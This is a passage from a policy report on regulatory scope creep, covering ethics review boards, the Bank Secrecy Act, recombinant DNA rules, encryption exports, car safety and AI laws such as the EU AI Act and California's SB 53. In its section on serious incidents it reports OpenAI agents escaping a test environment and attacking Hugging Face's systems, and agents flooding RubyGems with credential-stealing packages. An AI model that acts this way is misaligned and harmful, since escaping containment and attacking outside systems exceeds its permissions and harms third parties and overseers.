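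Under the Act, an institution that wanted Public Health Service money for "biomedical or behavioral research" on people had to set up an institutional review board, a committee that approves studies before they begin. The scope of "behavioral" was open to dispute from the start. The Public Health Service had required committee review of the research it funded since 1966, and soon made clear that this included the social sciences. Interviewers were therefore at least partly within the mandate in 1974, even if legislators were mainly thinking about doctors.

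In 1979 federal officials proposed rules that would have covered much social research. Social scientists protested that adults should not need a committee's permission to talk to each other, and the final rules of January 1981 exempted most surveys and interviews unless the answers were identifiable and could harm the respondent. The rules defined research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". In 1991 more than a dozen federal agencies adopted a shared version, now known as the Common Rule.

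The exemption stayed in the rules but then lost much of its force. In 1995 the federal office in charge advised universities not to let researchers decide whether their own projects were exempt. A sociologist with an exempt project now had to ask the board, or someone else at the university, to confirm that it did not need review. A few years later the office suspended research at several medical centres, including Duke University's, over failures in the oversight of their studies, and universities became more cautious generally. Many had also promised the government to apply the federal rules to all their research, whoever funded it.

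Some boards asked oral historians, who record named people's memories, to submit their questions in advance, conceal the speakers' names or destroy the tapes, which would have defeated the purpose of the work. In 2003 the federal office agreed with two historians' associations that oral history did not generally count as research under the rules. But it then gave examples of projects that might count, and many boards carried on as before.

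A group at the University of Illinois led by C. K. Gunsalus popularised the phrase "mission creep" for this in a 2005 white paper. They argued that the effort boards spent on paperwork and low-risk projects left less attention for dangerous ones. In *Ethical Imperialism* (2010), the historian Zachary Schrag argued that officials had extended medical rules to the social sciences with little evidence of harm and little advice from social scientists. Defenders of review reply that an interview can expose someone to arrest, dismissal or violence, and that a researcher keen to start may judge the danger poorly. This is a good argument for reviewing some interviews, but it does not justify much of what boards asked of oral historians.

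Green, Lowery and colleagues measured part of the burden in 2006, after submitting the same low-risk study of medical practice to 43 sites of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted it, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too risky. The process took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. Their results show how much discretion the same rules gave local boards, though the study was not oral history. The benefits are harder to measure, and in 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that federal agencies look for ways to assess how well the boards protect people.

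The government partly retreated in a revised Common Rule, published in January 2017. Most institutions had to follow it from January 2019, 24 years after the 1995 advice. The revision excludes oral history, journalism, biography and historical scholarship that focus directly on the specific people they describe. It also widens the exemptions and ends routine yearly reviews for many low-risk studies. The rule still covers sociologists and anthropologists who use interviews to draw general conclusions.

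This is the clearest case of creep among the three histories. The 1974 Act passed by an ordinary vote, and agencies made the rules of 1981, 1991 and 2017 openly, under delegated power. But between 1995 and 2017, guidance and the universities' own caution turned an exemption into something close to a requirement for prior approval. The subject and degree of control changed more than the purpose, since everyone involved still said they were protecting participants.

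AI developers also need things from the government, so they could be just as cautious. However, universities depend heavily on federal research grants, while the largest AI developers get most of their money from customers and investors and can afford to challenge an official's interpretation. An academic AI group is in a weaker position, much like the oral historians.

### The Bank Secrecy Act

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 in response to "large currency deposits of illicit profits", according to the *BSA Timeline* from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that now runs the system. Congress wanted banks to send reports that would be highly useful to investigators, but it did not specify how large a cash transaction had to be to require one. Treasury set the threshold at $10,000 in a 1972 regulation (GAO, *Currency Transaction Reports*, 2024).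 Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute writes that $10,000 would have bought two Corvettes in the 1970s, and that the Supreme Court accepted the threshold only because the sum was "abnormally large" at the time.

| Year | Change | Who made it | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Banks report cash transactions above $10,000 | Treasury | Delegated rule |
| 1987 | Banks add together a person's cash transactions in one day | Treasury | Delegated rule, aimed at evasion |
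| 1992 | Treasury may require reports of suspicious activity | Congress | Legislated extension |
| 2001 | Intelligence and counter-terrorism join the Act's purposes | Congress | Legislated extension |
| 2013 | The mandatory electronic form adds details such as gender and industry | FinCEN | Mild creep, because most police agencies rarely use these two |
| 2026 | Banks may report activity that suggests undocumented workers | Treasury | Probable creep in purpose |
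| 1972 to now | Inflation reduces the real value of $10,000 | Nobody | Policy drift |

Currency reports are almost mechanical, but the suspicious activity reports introduced under the 1992 law require a bank to form an opinion about its customer. James Freis, a former FinCEN director, noted that the new reports replaced the criminal referral forms banks had used before. Splitting a deposit to stay below $10,000 and avoid a currency report is a federal crime, and banks must file suspicious activity reports on customers who appear to do it. They flagged more than 900,000 such cases in every fiscal year from 2019 to 2023.

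The 2001 expansion came in the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September. The Act added intelligence work "to protect against international terrorism" to the purpose clause in U.S. Code's *§ 5311. Declaration of purpose*. Another section lets police ask banks, through FinCEN, whether they hold a suspect's accounts. Police made 1,065 such requests in fiscal year 2025, only 58 of which concerned terrorism, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The section covered money laundering from the start, so police were using a power that Congress had openly given them, even though the small share of terrorism cases looks like creep.

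### How inflation widened the reporting rule

GAO calculated that $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023, so prices had risen by a factor of about 7.29 in 51 years. This is roughly 4% a year:

7.288^(1/51) − 1 ≈ 0.04

At that rate, a fixed sum loses half its value about every 18 years. The $10,000 threshold in 2023 was therefore equivalent to about $1,372 in 1972 (10,000 ÷ 7.288).

Suppose a restaurant deposited $1,400 in cash each Monday in 1972. The bank had nothing to report, because the deposit was far below the $10,000 threshold. If the restaurant has the same number of customers in 2023 and has raised its prices with inflation, it deposits 1,400 × 7.288, or about $10,200. The bank must now file a report every week, unless the restaurant qualifies for an exemption, even though neither the business nor the regulation has changed.

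GAO estimates that indexing the reporting threshold to inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Institutions filed 20.9 million reports in fiscal year 2023, so indexing would have reduced that to at most about 2.1 million. Even a $20,000 threshold would have reduced it by 65%, to about 7.3 million.

GAO says only that inflation may have contributed to the 62% rise in filings between 2002 and 2023. Other changes also affect the total. Americans have moved from cash to cards, which reduces reports, while software has become better at adding up small transactions, which increases them.

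Nobody voted to extend the rule to ordinary restaurants, but officials had several chances to prevent it. FinCEN examined a higher threshold with an advisory group in 2004 and asked for views again in 2019, but left the threshold unchanged both times. Congress then ordered Treasury to report on the threshold by January 2022, and Treasury had still not done so in July 2024. The widening looks accidental in the first decades, but later it was partly the result of a choice not to act.

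The three-part test does not fit this case neatly. The regulation has always set the figure at $10,000, so no official has exceeded its text, and no official act extended the rule from large transactions to fairly ordinary ones. But if the baseline is what $10,000 was worth in 1972, the rule now covers far more people.

### Reports, their uses and the changes of 2026

Financial institutions had filed nearly 50 million currency reports by April 1993, according to GAO's *Money Laundering*, and the volume was already making analysis difficult. In fiscal year 2025 alone, they filed 21.5 million, along with 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. Using FinCEN's cost estimate, GAO calculated that a currency report costs about $3.40 to file, while several banks and credit unions put the cost between $10 and $81. The 2025 currency reports would therefore have cost about $73 million to file by GAO's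 calculation, or between $215 million and $1.7 billion by the institutions' estimates.

Police used FinCEN's main portal to open only about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023. FinCEN's figures imply that only about 1% of the investigations that the criminal division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened in 2025 began with a currency report. However, about two thirds of all the investigations it opened that year had a currency report on the main suspect, so the reports seem more useful for looking people up than for finding new crimes.

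Because these reports are useful to police, many agencies want to keep the reporting threshold low. About 76% of police agencies told GAO that raising it would hurt their ability to fight crime. The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) shows that at least two thirds of the investigations based solely on a currency report involved reports totaling less than $20,000. Yet in GAO's survey, an estimated 64% of agencies could have used suspicious activity reports instead with similar efficiency. Police might lose some cases under a higher threshold, but that does not show that they need all 21.5 million currency reports.

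Congress also tried to reduce the volume of reports in 1994, when it told Treasury to exempt more routine customers. Treasury did so, but large banks behaved much as the universities did. They told GAO that they seldom use the exemptions because claiming one takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing a report.

The government both widened and narrowed reporting rules in 2026. Certain money services businesses near the south-western border had to report cash transactions of $1,000 to $10,000 from 7 March, according to PolicyRisk's *New Rules Proposed to Fight Money Laundering Better*. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) described the requirement in Texas and New Mexico in September. Even at 2023 prices, $1,000 is worth about $137 in 1972 dollars.

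In June, Baltimore Star's *US widens bank reporting rules tied to immigration efforts* reported that Treasury had also expanded the grounds for a suspicious activity report to include possible undocumented workers, after a May executive order on customers' citizenship status. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the advisory "does not ask banks to become immigration officers". Whether this is scope creep is arguable, because employing undocumented workers can involve tax fraud and other crimes, and the law's vague purpose of helping "criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations" could cover a great deal. The case for calling it creep is still fairly good, because officials used guidance to turn a system for tracing dirty money towards immigration enforcement.

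In other areas the government pulled back or considered doing so. In April FinCEN proposed to reduce the burden of banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. Roland reported in July that the proposal did not include the higher reporting threshold that members of both parties wanted (*US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). In September Bessent said Treasury was working on higher thresholds that would take account of how long a bank had known its customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

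FinCEN also dropped a plan that would have widened the system. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* describes a six-year-old proposal to collect identifying information on much smaller international transfers and to include cryptocurrency. According to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*, the withdrawal took effect on 9 November and kept the threshold at $3,000 instead of lowering it to $250.

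AI laws that require reporting could see the same reuse of information and the same drift. But about 335,000 institutions and other filers report to FinCEN, mostly about their customers, while only a few companies build frontier models, and SB 53 mainly requires them to report on themselves. Legislators can tie a dollar amount to an official price index, but no such index exists for training computation.

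## When have safety mandates stayed narrow or shrunk?

American officials have also relaxed safety rules, or lost the ability to make strong ones, for recombinant DNA research, encryption exports and car design. In each case, they ended up with less control over what they had first set out to regulate, though they sometimes gained control over something else.

### Recombinant DNA research

In 1972 scientists first reported making recombinant DNA by joining genes from different species, a technique they later used to make bacteria produce insulin. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers worldwide to postpone certain experiments until somebody had assessed the risks. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to write guidelines. In February 1975, 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre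 in California and recommended that most of the experiments go ahead with suitable precautions.

NIH issued the guidelines in mid-1976. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes four levels of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, while at P4 scientists worked through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets. The guidelines also set levels of biological containment, meaning the use of microbes that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, and banned some experiments.

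Evidence soon began to favour looser rules. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In December 1978 NIH lowered containment requirements generally and exempted the experiments it thought least risky. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the new guidelines also suggested that the burden of proof should fall on those who wanted special precautions. Over the next four years, NIH changed the guidelines about every three months and exempted many more experiments.

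NIH could move this fast partly because the guidelines were a condition of its funding, so it could change them without a vote in Congress. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, but none reached the floor of either chamber. If one had passed, loosening the rules might have required another act of Congress.

NIH enforced the funding condition in at least one case. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, used the technique on two patients abroad without authorisation, and NIH penalised him through his grants. The condition did not cover private companies. NIH invited them to comply voluntarily, but several cities and two states made the guidelines legally binding.

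NIH also relied on an expert body, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. Its original 14 members were all scientists, who as a group had an obvious interest in being allowed to do the experiments. From 1978 it had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

The 1978 revision also included a procedure for further changes. Anyone could propose one, and NIH published it at least 30 days before the committee discussed it at an open meeting. The committee then voted, and an official published a final decision. The 1976 guidelines had no such procedure. In his foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, the ethicist LeRoy Walters suggests that this may have been a bigger problem than their strictness, because any proposal to revise them could look like an attempt to break them.

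Walters estimates that the episode delayed the research by two or three years at most. His estimate may be generous, because he served three terms on the committee and admires its work. By early 1979, Maxine Singer, one of the scientists who had first urged caution, was worried that NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly.

By about 1982 the committee had nearly finished the job it was set up to do, but over the next few years it gradually took on the review of human gene therapy. Its members, who had mostly been concerned with what might escape from a laboratory, were now judging trials on patients. NIH eventually stopped reviewing individual trials because its reviews duplicated the FDA's, and it gave the committee a new name and a broader advisory role (NIH, 2019).

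The guidelines may soon expand again. In August 2026 NIH (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would also cover natural pathogens, toxins and prions, which are infectious proteins. The draft would stop covering genetically modified plants and let a single committee member approve some lower-risk work. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* describes a separate federal policy that now prohibits "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. NIH has paused the projects it funds that might fall into this category. Officials can therefore tighten funding conditions as easily as they can relax them.

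### Encryption exports

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War it was almost entirely a military technology, and the US government classified it as a munition. An exporter needed a separate licence for each product and customer, and the National Security Agency (NSA) advised on whether to grant it.

In the 1970s academics began to publish important work on encryption. An NSA employee unofficially warned a professional society that a talk by Stanford researchers could violate export law, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The researchers gave the talk anyway, after their university consulted its lawyers. The government had more success restricting encryption products than research. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century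 and the 21st*, argue that officials came to use export controls at least as much for their domestic effect as for their effect abroad.

Congress had never restricted encryption at home. But a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and making one version with strong encryption for Americans and another with weak encryption for export was expensive. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere. Diffie and Landau both worked for a computer company, Sun Microsystems, and opposed the controls, but their account of the incentives is convincing. If they are right, encryption control underwent scope creep before it was cut back, because officials used a power over foreign trade to limit what Americans could buy.

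The government first loosened the controls according to key length. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so finding a 56-bit key by trying every value takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long as finding a 40-bit key. In 1992 a personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month, so it would have needed around 5,500 years to break a 56-bit key.

| Date | What companies could export more freely | Main remaining condition |
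|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Products with approved algorithms and keys of up to 40 bits | A streamlined approval |
| Late 1996 | Products with 56-bit keys | A promise to develop "key recovery" within two years |
| 1998 | Products with 56-bit keys, without that promise | A one-time government review |
| January 2000 | Products of any key length, for most customers outside government | A one-time review, and reports on some sales |
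| October 2000 | The same products, for government customers too in 23 countries | A review, but generally no 30-day wait |
| June 2002 | Mass-market products with keys over 64 bits, without a licence | A 30-day review |

Key recovery meant designing a product so that a third party, and therefore the police, could obtain the key. So the 1996 step relaxed one control while using that control to influence how companies designed their products. The government dropped the requirement two years later, when many customers already wanted 128-bit keys.

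Meanwhile, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program's source code (the form people write and read) online, which the government treated as an export. He argued that the licensing rules were a prior restraint because they made him get official permission before speaking. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed 2–1. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadlines and no need to defend a refusal in court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001).

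The Ninth Circuit withdrew the judgment less than five months later, on 30 September, so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then issued looser rules, and the rehearing never took place. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the case went back to the trial court in April 2000, where Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome.

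Other judges disagreed about whether code was speech. One in Washington upheld the State Department's export controls on a diskette of code, although the department had let the same code leave the country in a printed book. In April 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that source code was protected speech but left open whether national security could justify the rules. The courts therefore put pressure on the government without settling whether it had the power to restrict code. Diffie and Landau say that officials were delighted to avoid a Supreme Court ruling.

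Software companies and privacy groups also pressed for change through Congress. A bill to relax the controls had 258 co-sponsors in the House. Together with its sponsor, they made up a clear majority of the 435 members but fell short of the 290 needed to override a veto. Two committees had rewritten the bill to allow strict controls. In September 1999, before the House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would relax the rules itself. Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. By acting first, the administration also kept powers that the bill would have taken away.

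The controls were becoming less useful in any case. Foreign companies could sell strong encryption, and programmers abroad could add it to open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change. The US military wanted to buy ordinary commercial products, but manufacturers would build strong security into those products only if they could also export them. European governments loosened their own rules after learning more about American electronic spying. Nobody can say how much each of these factors mattered, because they all happened within a few years.

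A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. He found almost no support and dropped the idea. In June 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002), the Commerce Department's export office, relaxed its encryption rules further. This is a good counterexample to the ratchet effect, because even in a severe crisis, officials did not take back a power they had recently given up. But Commerce kept its general licensing system, and in June 2026 it used the same body of export regulations to reach Anthropic's models.

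### Car safety

Congress voted unanimously in 1966 to regulate car safety. It created the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), mainly to write standards that would make manufacturers develop safety technology they would not have pursued otherwise. Congress added the power to order recalls of defective vehicles almost as an afterthought.

By the mid-1980s the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had largely stopped writing important standards and was mostly ordering recalls. Mashaw and Harfst (2017), in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, attribute much of this change to the courts. NHTSA lost six of the ten court cases decided about its standards between 1968 and 1978, including challenges to its rules on antilock brakes and on "passive restraints", such as airbags, which work without any action by the occupant.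 The law let manufacturers sue before trying to comply, and judges then asked for real-world proof that a technology was practicable. NHTSA could hardly supply that proof for technology that few cars had yet.

The courts were much more receptive to recalls. In several cases they accepted that NHTSA could prove a defect by showing that more than a trivial number of safety-related parts had failed, without showing why they had failed or that anyone had been hurt.

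Congress pushed in the same direction. A court had struck down most of the passive-restraint rule, but because of the part that remained, many 1974 cars had a device that stopped the engine from starting until people fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated it. Supporters estimated that it might save 10,000 lives a year, but Congress banned NHTSA from requiring it or any seat-belt buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. The same law strengthened recalls by making manufacturers pay for repairs and letting the agency inspect their factories. Later, the White House required increasingly strict cost-benefit analysis of standards but not of recalls.

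Manufacturers recalled about 15 million vehicles under the agency's oversight from 1966 to 1970, and more than 39 million from 1976 to 1980. But recalls were a poor substitute for standards. In a federal survey of 5,471 crashes, vehicle condition caused only 130, or 2.4%. Mashaw and Harfst mention one econometric study that found fewer accidents among recalled models, but they think the overall benefits of recalls are unproven.

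The legal scholar Cary Coglianese disputes much of this history. In 2013 testimony to Congress, which Mashaw and Harfst quote, he said that NHTSA had continued to issue many rules, that recalls had not risen after its court defeats, and that it had not lost an unusual share of its cases overall. But he also found that the number of final rule documents it published fell from an average of 49 a year from 1967 to 1976 to 19 a year in the following decade.

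Mashaw and Harfst reply that the number of rules matters less than what they do. They cite NHTSA research that attributed 97.5% of the lives saved by its standards in 2002 to seven standards, all with origins in the early 1970s or before. Many of the agency's later rules only required equipment that manufacturers were already installing. This is persuasive evidence that the later standards were weak, but it does not prove that the courts were the cause, since the Reagan administration also wanted less regulation of the car industry.

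NHTSA kept its statutory power to set standards, so its mandate shrank mostly in practice, and its recall power grew. In some recent years the agency has recalled more vehicles than Americans bought new. It has also issued policy statements that it calls non-binding but says it might enforce through recalls, so it may be able to expand its control again without writing a rule. The retreat from setting standards may also have led to more deaths, particularly because of the long delay in requiring airbags.

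### How often do mandates widen?

Well-known examples are a biased sample. Scholars and campaigners write about agencies that have outgrown their tasks because the change is interesting and annoys people, but few write about an office that has done the same limited job for fifty years.

Suppose a country creates 100 safety mandates and ten widen. Scholars write about all ten, but about only three of the 90 that stay narrow. A reader of this literature would find that ten of 13 mandates had widened, or 77%, when the true rate was 10%. Adding the histories of DNA research, encryption and cars to those of drugs, ethics review and bank reporting does not correct this bias. The result is an even split only because the first three are known examples of retreat and the last three are known examples of growth.

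Counts of regulatory text avoid this bias because they cover every federal regulation. Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin (2017) introduced the best known of these, RegData, with figures for each industry and agency from 1997 to 2012. Its software counts words that create a legal duty, such as "shall" and "must". This is better than counting pages because, as the Mercatus Center notes, pages of regulation can differ greatly in what they require.

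The results of deregulation can differ greatly from official claims. In *Can Trump's Regulatory Reforms Be Measured?*, McLaughlin (2026) reports that the White House counted 646 deregulatory actions in the first eight months of fiscal year 2025. Only 218 of them affected the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the federal government's permanent rules. By McLaughlin's own measure, the number of restrictions in the code had fallen by 9,751, or 0.87%, which implies that more than a million remained.

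But the number of restrictions is a poor measure of scope. A new statute can add thousands, which would be an extension by the legislature. An agency can also add detail without leaving its original subject, or add text to relax a rule. NIH's 1978 proposal to loosen the DNA guidelines filled 136 pages of the Federal Register, including supporting documents.

Scope can also grow while the text stays the same. Counting words would not have revealed that inflation was bringing ordinary restaurants under the $10,000 reporting rule, or that Commerce had sent its letter to Anthropic. McLaughlin calls guidance like that letter regulatory "dark matter" and recommends tracking it separately, along with enforcement.

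Simkovic and Zhang (2019), in *Measuring Regulation*, use jobs and wages instead of text. They estimate the share of labour costs spent on regulatory tasks in more than 270 industries from 1990 to 2017, and report that their index detects the effects of regulation better than word counts do. The index may therefore capture some of the burden of guidance. But it cannot show whether an agency has gone beyond its purpose, because a company could also need more compliance staff if officials started to enforce an old mandate properly.

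Political scientists who study "policy accumulation" count the policies that governments have in force. Hinterleitner (2023) reviews this literature in *The growth of policies, rules, and regulations* and notes growing evidence that government work has become more comprehensive and demanding in recent decades. Limberg, Knill and Steinebach examined social and environmental policy in 21 wealthy countries from 1980 to 2015 in *Growing state activity and complex policy systems*. They found that the size and complexity of the countries' sets of policies varied substantially. Fernández-i-Marín, Knill and Steinebach studied how political parties affected the growth of social policy in 22 countries over 30 years, counting the targets of policies and the instruments governments used.

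These studies are systematic, but they follow whole fields of policy. A field can grow because a government creates new agencies, even if no agency's mandate widens. To estimate how often scope creep happens, researchers would need to randomly sample mandates when legislatures adopt them, record the purpose and limits of each, and check them all again after, say, twenty years. They would also have to separate extensions passed by legislatures from reinterpretations of existing mandates.

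### What might explain the difference?

A working procedure for revision has the best support. The DNA guidelines can be compared before and after they had one, because the agency and the subject stayed the same. NIH took two and a half years to make its first major revision, but after adopting a procedure it made changes about every three months. Evidence of safety was also building up, so the procedure probably explains only part of the faster pace. Officials could also revise the ethics rules and the bank-reporting threshold, but they took decades to revise the rules and still have not raised the threshold.

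This kind of evidence may be harder to get for AI. The Falmouth experts could reach a lasting conclusion about a bacterial strain because it stayed much the same from year to year. Developers replace frontier models every few months, and a test that shows one model to be safe may be weak evidence about the next.

Organised opposition probably also helped. Car manufacturers and software companies had money and lawyers, and molecular biologists had prestige and seats on the committee. Oral historians had much less influence over university review boards. But banks are also rich and well organised, and their reporting duties have grown for most of the past fifty years.

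Court rulings seem to keep a mandate narrow only if the legislature accepts them. After judges rejected NHTSA's standards, Congress restricted the agency further. But when the Supreme Court read the drug law narrowly in 1911, Congress widened it the next year.

Safety mandates may also be more likely to stay narrow or shrink if no disaster occurs. Nobody had shown any harm from recombinant DNA by 1983, whereas deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide led directly to a stronger drug law. Yet the government kept loosening encryption controls after the attacks of 2001, and the car regulator retreated while Americans continued to die in crashes.

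Six cases are too few to show which of these four conditions matters most, because the conditions can be present or absent in 16 combinations and six cases can cover at most six of those. Whether a mandate seems to have stayed narrow or shrunk can also depend on when the study period ends. In 1982 the DNA committee appeared to be giving up its powers, but three years later it was preparing to review experiments on patients.

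## Which AI safety laws could be widened without a new vote?

The EU's AI Act can be extended without a new vote in more ways than any of the American state laws on frontier models. The European Commission can change which models the act's strictest rules cover, and it can make a company withdraw a model. California, New York and Illinois wrote their definitions into statute and gave no official an express power to block a release. But each state's law has at least one clause that an agency or a company could stretch.

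### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it had in mind AI systems with a specific purpose, such as screening job applicants. Legislators added a section on general-purpose models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The act came into force in August 2024. The addition greatly extended the bill, but it was not scope creep, because the European Parliament and national governments approved it openly before there was any mandate to exceed.

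The heaviest duties fall on companies whose models pose "systemic risk". The act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and significantly affects the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The harm must also be able to spread at scale. This definition is still so broad that an official could argue in good faith that mass unemployment or political polarisation harms society as a whole.

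The act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its developer has used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists the criteria, including the model's size, test results and number of users. Under one of them, officials presume that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, so popularity can count as a reason for designation.

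The Commission can move the threshold too. The act requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It would use a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council, where national governments vote, objects within three months. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, which is 361 of 720, so absences count against an objection. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to move the threshold. In California, by contrast, a new definition applies only if legislators vote for it.

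The stated reasons for the power limit it somewhat. If the Commission lowered the threshold to 10^24 because new methods had made smaller models as capable as today's leading models, it would be doing what legislators asked. Lowering it to put cheap chatbots under the same burdens as their larger competitors would be scope creep by the three-part test. A court might struggle to tell which had happened, because the Commission could describe both as keeping up with technology.

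One important threshold appears in the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rather than in the act. Under these guidelines, the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, images or video. Companies above this figure have lighter duties, mainly to document the model, respect copyright and summarise the training data. The guidelines are only the Commission's reading of the law, so the Commission can revise the figure without any legislative procedure, though the EU's courts have the last word on what the act means.

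The Commission's strongest power over models is in Article 93. Where "necessary and appropriate", it may request that a company restrict access to a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

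Under this article, the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Oddly, the clause on withdrawal and recall has no such condition and isn't limited to models with systemic risk. This wording would give officials the most room to increase their control over models without changing the text, although EU law generally requires them to act proportionately and a company could challenge a fine in court.

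The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's digital omnibus, a November 2025 proposal to amend the act, mainly sought to postpone the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. It did not propose changing the 10^25 presumption or the recall clause. It did propose that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, also supervise many of the systems that companies build on their own models. That change would widen the office's remit considerably, but it would require a vote.

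Most companies deal more with a code of practice than with the act itself, and they can sign the code to show that they comply. The code lists a few systemic risks that signatories must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offences, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. In practice, this list makes the act's broad definition much narrower. The code is voluntary, but the Commission has indicated that signatories can expect "increased trust", so refusing to sign puts a company at a disadvantage. The AI Office can organise a revision of the code without going back to Parliament, and a revision could add risks to the list.

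### What counts as a serious incident?

The Commission has already given the term "serious incident" a broader meaning than the act's text suggests. A company whose model has systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Legislators defined the term for AI systems before they added the rules on models, and they did not adapt it. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment.

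In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Of the about 1,200 AI agents involved, 700 joined the attack. The attack caused no physical damage, and "property" in the definition seems to mean physical objects. The Institute for Law & AI points out that, on a literal reading, OpenAI did not have to report the incident.

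The Commission's guidelines, however, also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, and the code of practice has similar wording. OpenAI, which had signed the code, reported the attack. By the three-part test, this reinterpretation widens the duty's subject. The purpose has not changed, since the duty exists to inform regulators about systemic risks, and the degree of control is limited to reporting. An incident-reporting rule that did not cover a break-in by 700 agents would be hard to defend. The institute also notes that the EU's highest court considers a provision's aims and context as well as its wording, so the Commission's reading could well survive a challenge.

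This method has no obvious stopping point. The institute suggests that the AI Office could use new guidelines to cover near misses and other kinds of systemic risk. The institute would also like to cover models that a company uses only internally, though it is unsure whether the act allows this. Each step might make people safer, but it would also extend the rules further without a vote by legislators.

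Companies can resist a wider reading of the act because the Commission's guidelines do not bind them. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a software package registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident to the AI Office, and the Commission would have to persuade a court that the act required a report.

### California's vetoed bill and its successor

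SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let officials extend its restrictions to more AI models without returning to the Legislature. As Ball describes it, the bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers could not have released such a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop them. From 2027, a new state body could have changed which models were covered by revising the threshold.

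SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, has a closed list of catastrophic risks, according to the text kept by AGORA. A risk counts only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Officials cannot interpret this definition to cover a biased chatbot or a wave of layoffs.

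Most of the duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, who must publish a safety framework and follow it. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no official the power to stop a release. It also sets no safety standards for the framework. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers only have to describe whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

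The framework is the easiest part of SB 53 to change, and the developer makes the changes. Once a company publishes a promise in its framework, breaking it violates state law. The Institute for Law & AI has advised technical staff at AI companies to press their employers to promise detailed reports on internal use, because the promise would then be legally binding. Officials or customers could apply the same pressure, so the law's requirements can grow without any change to its text. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

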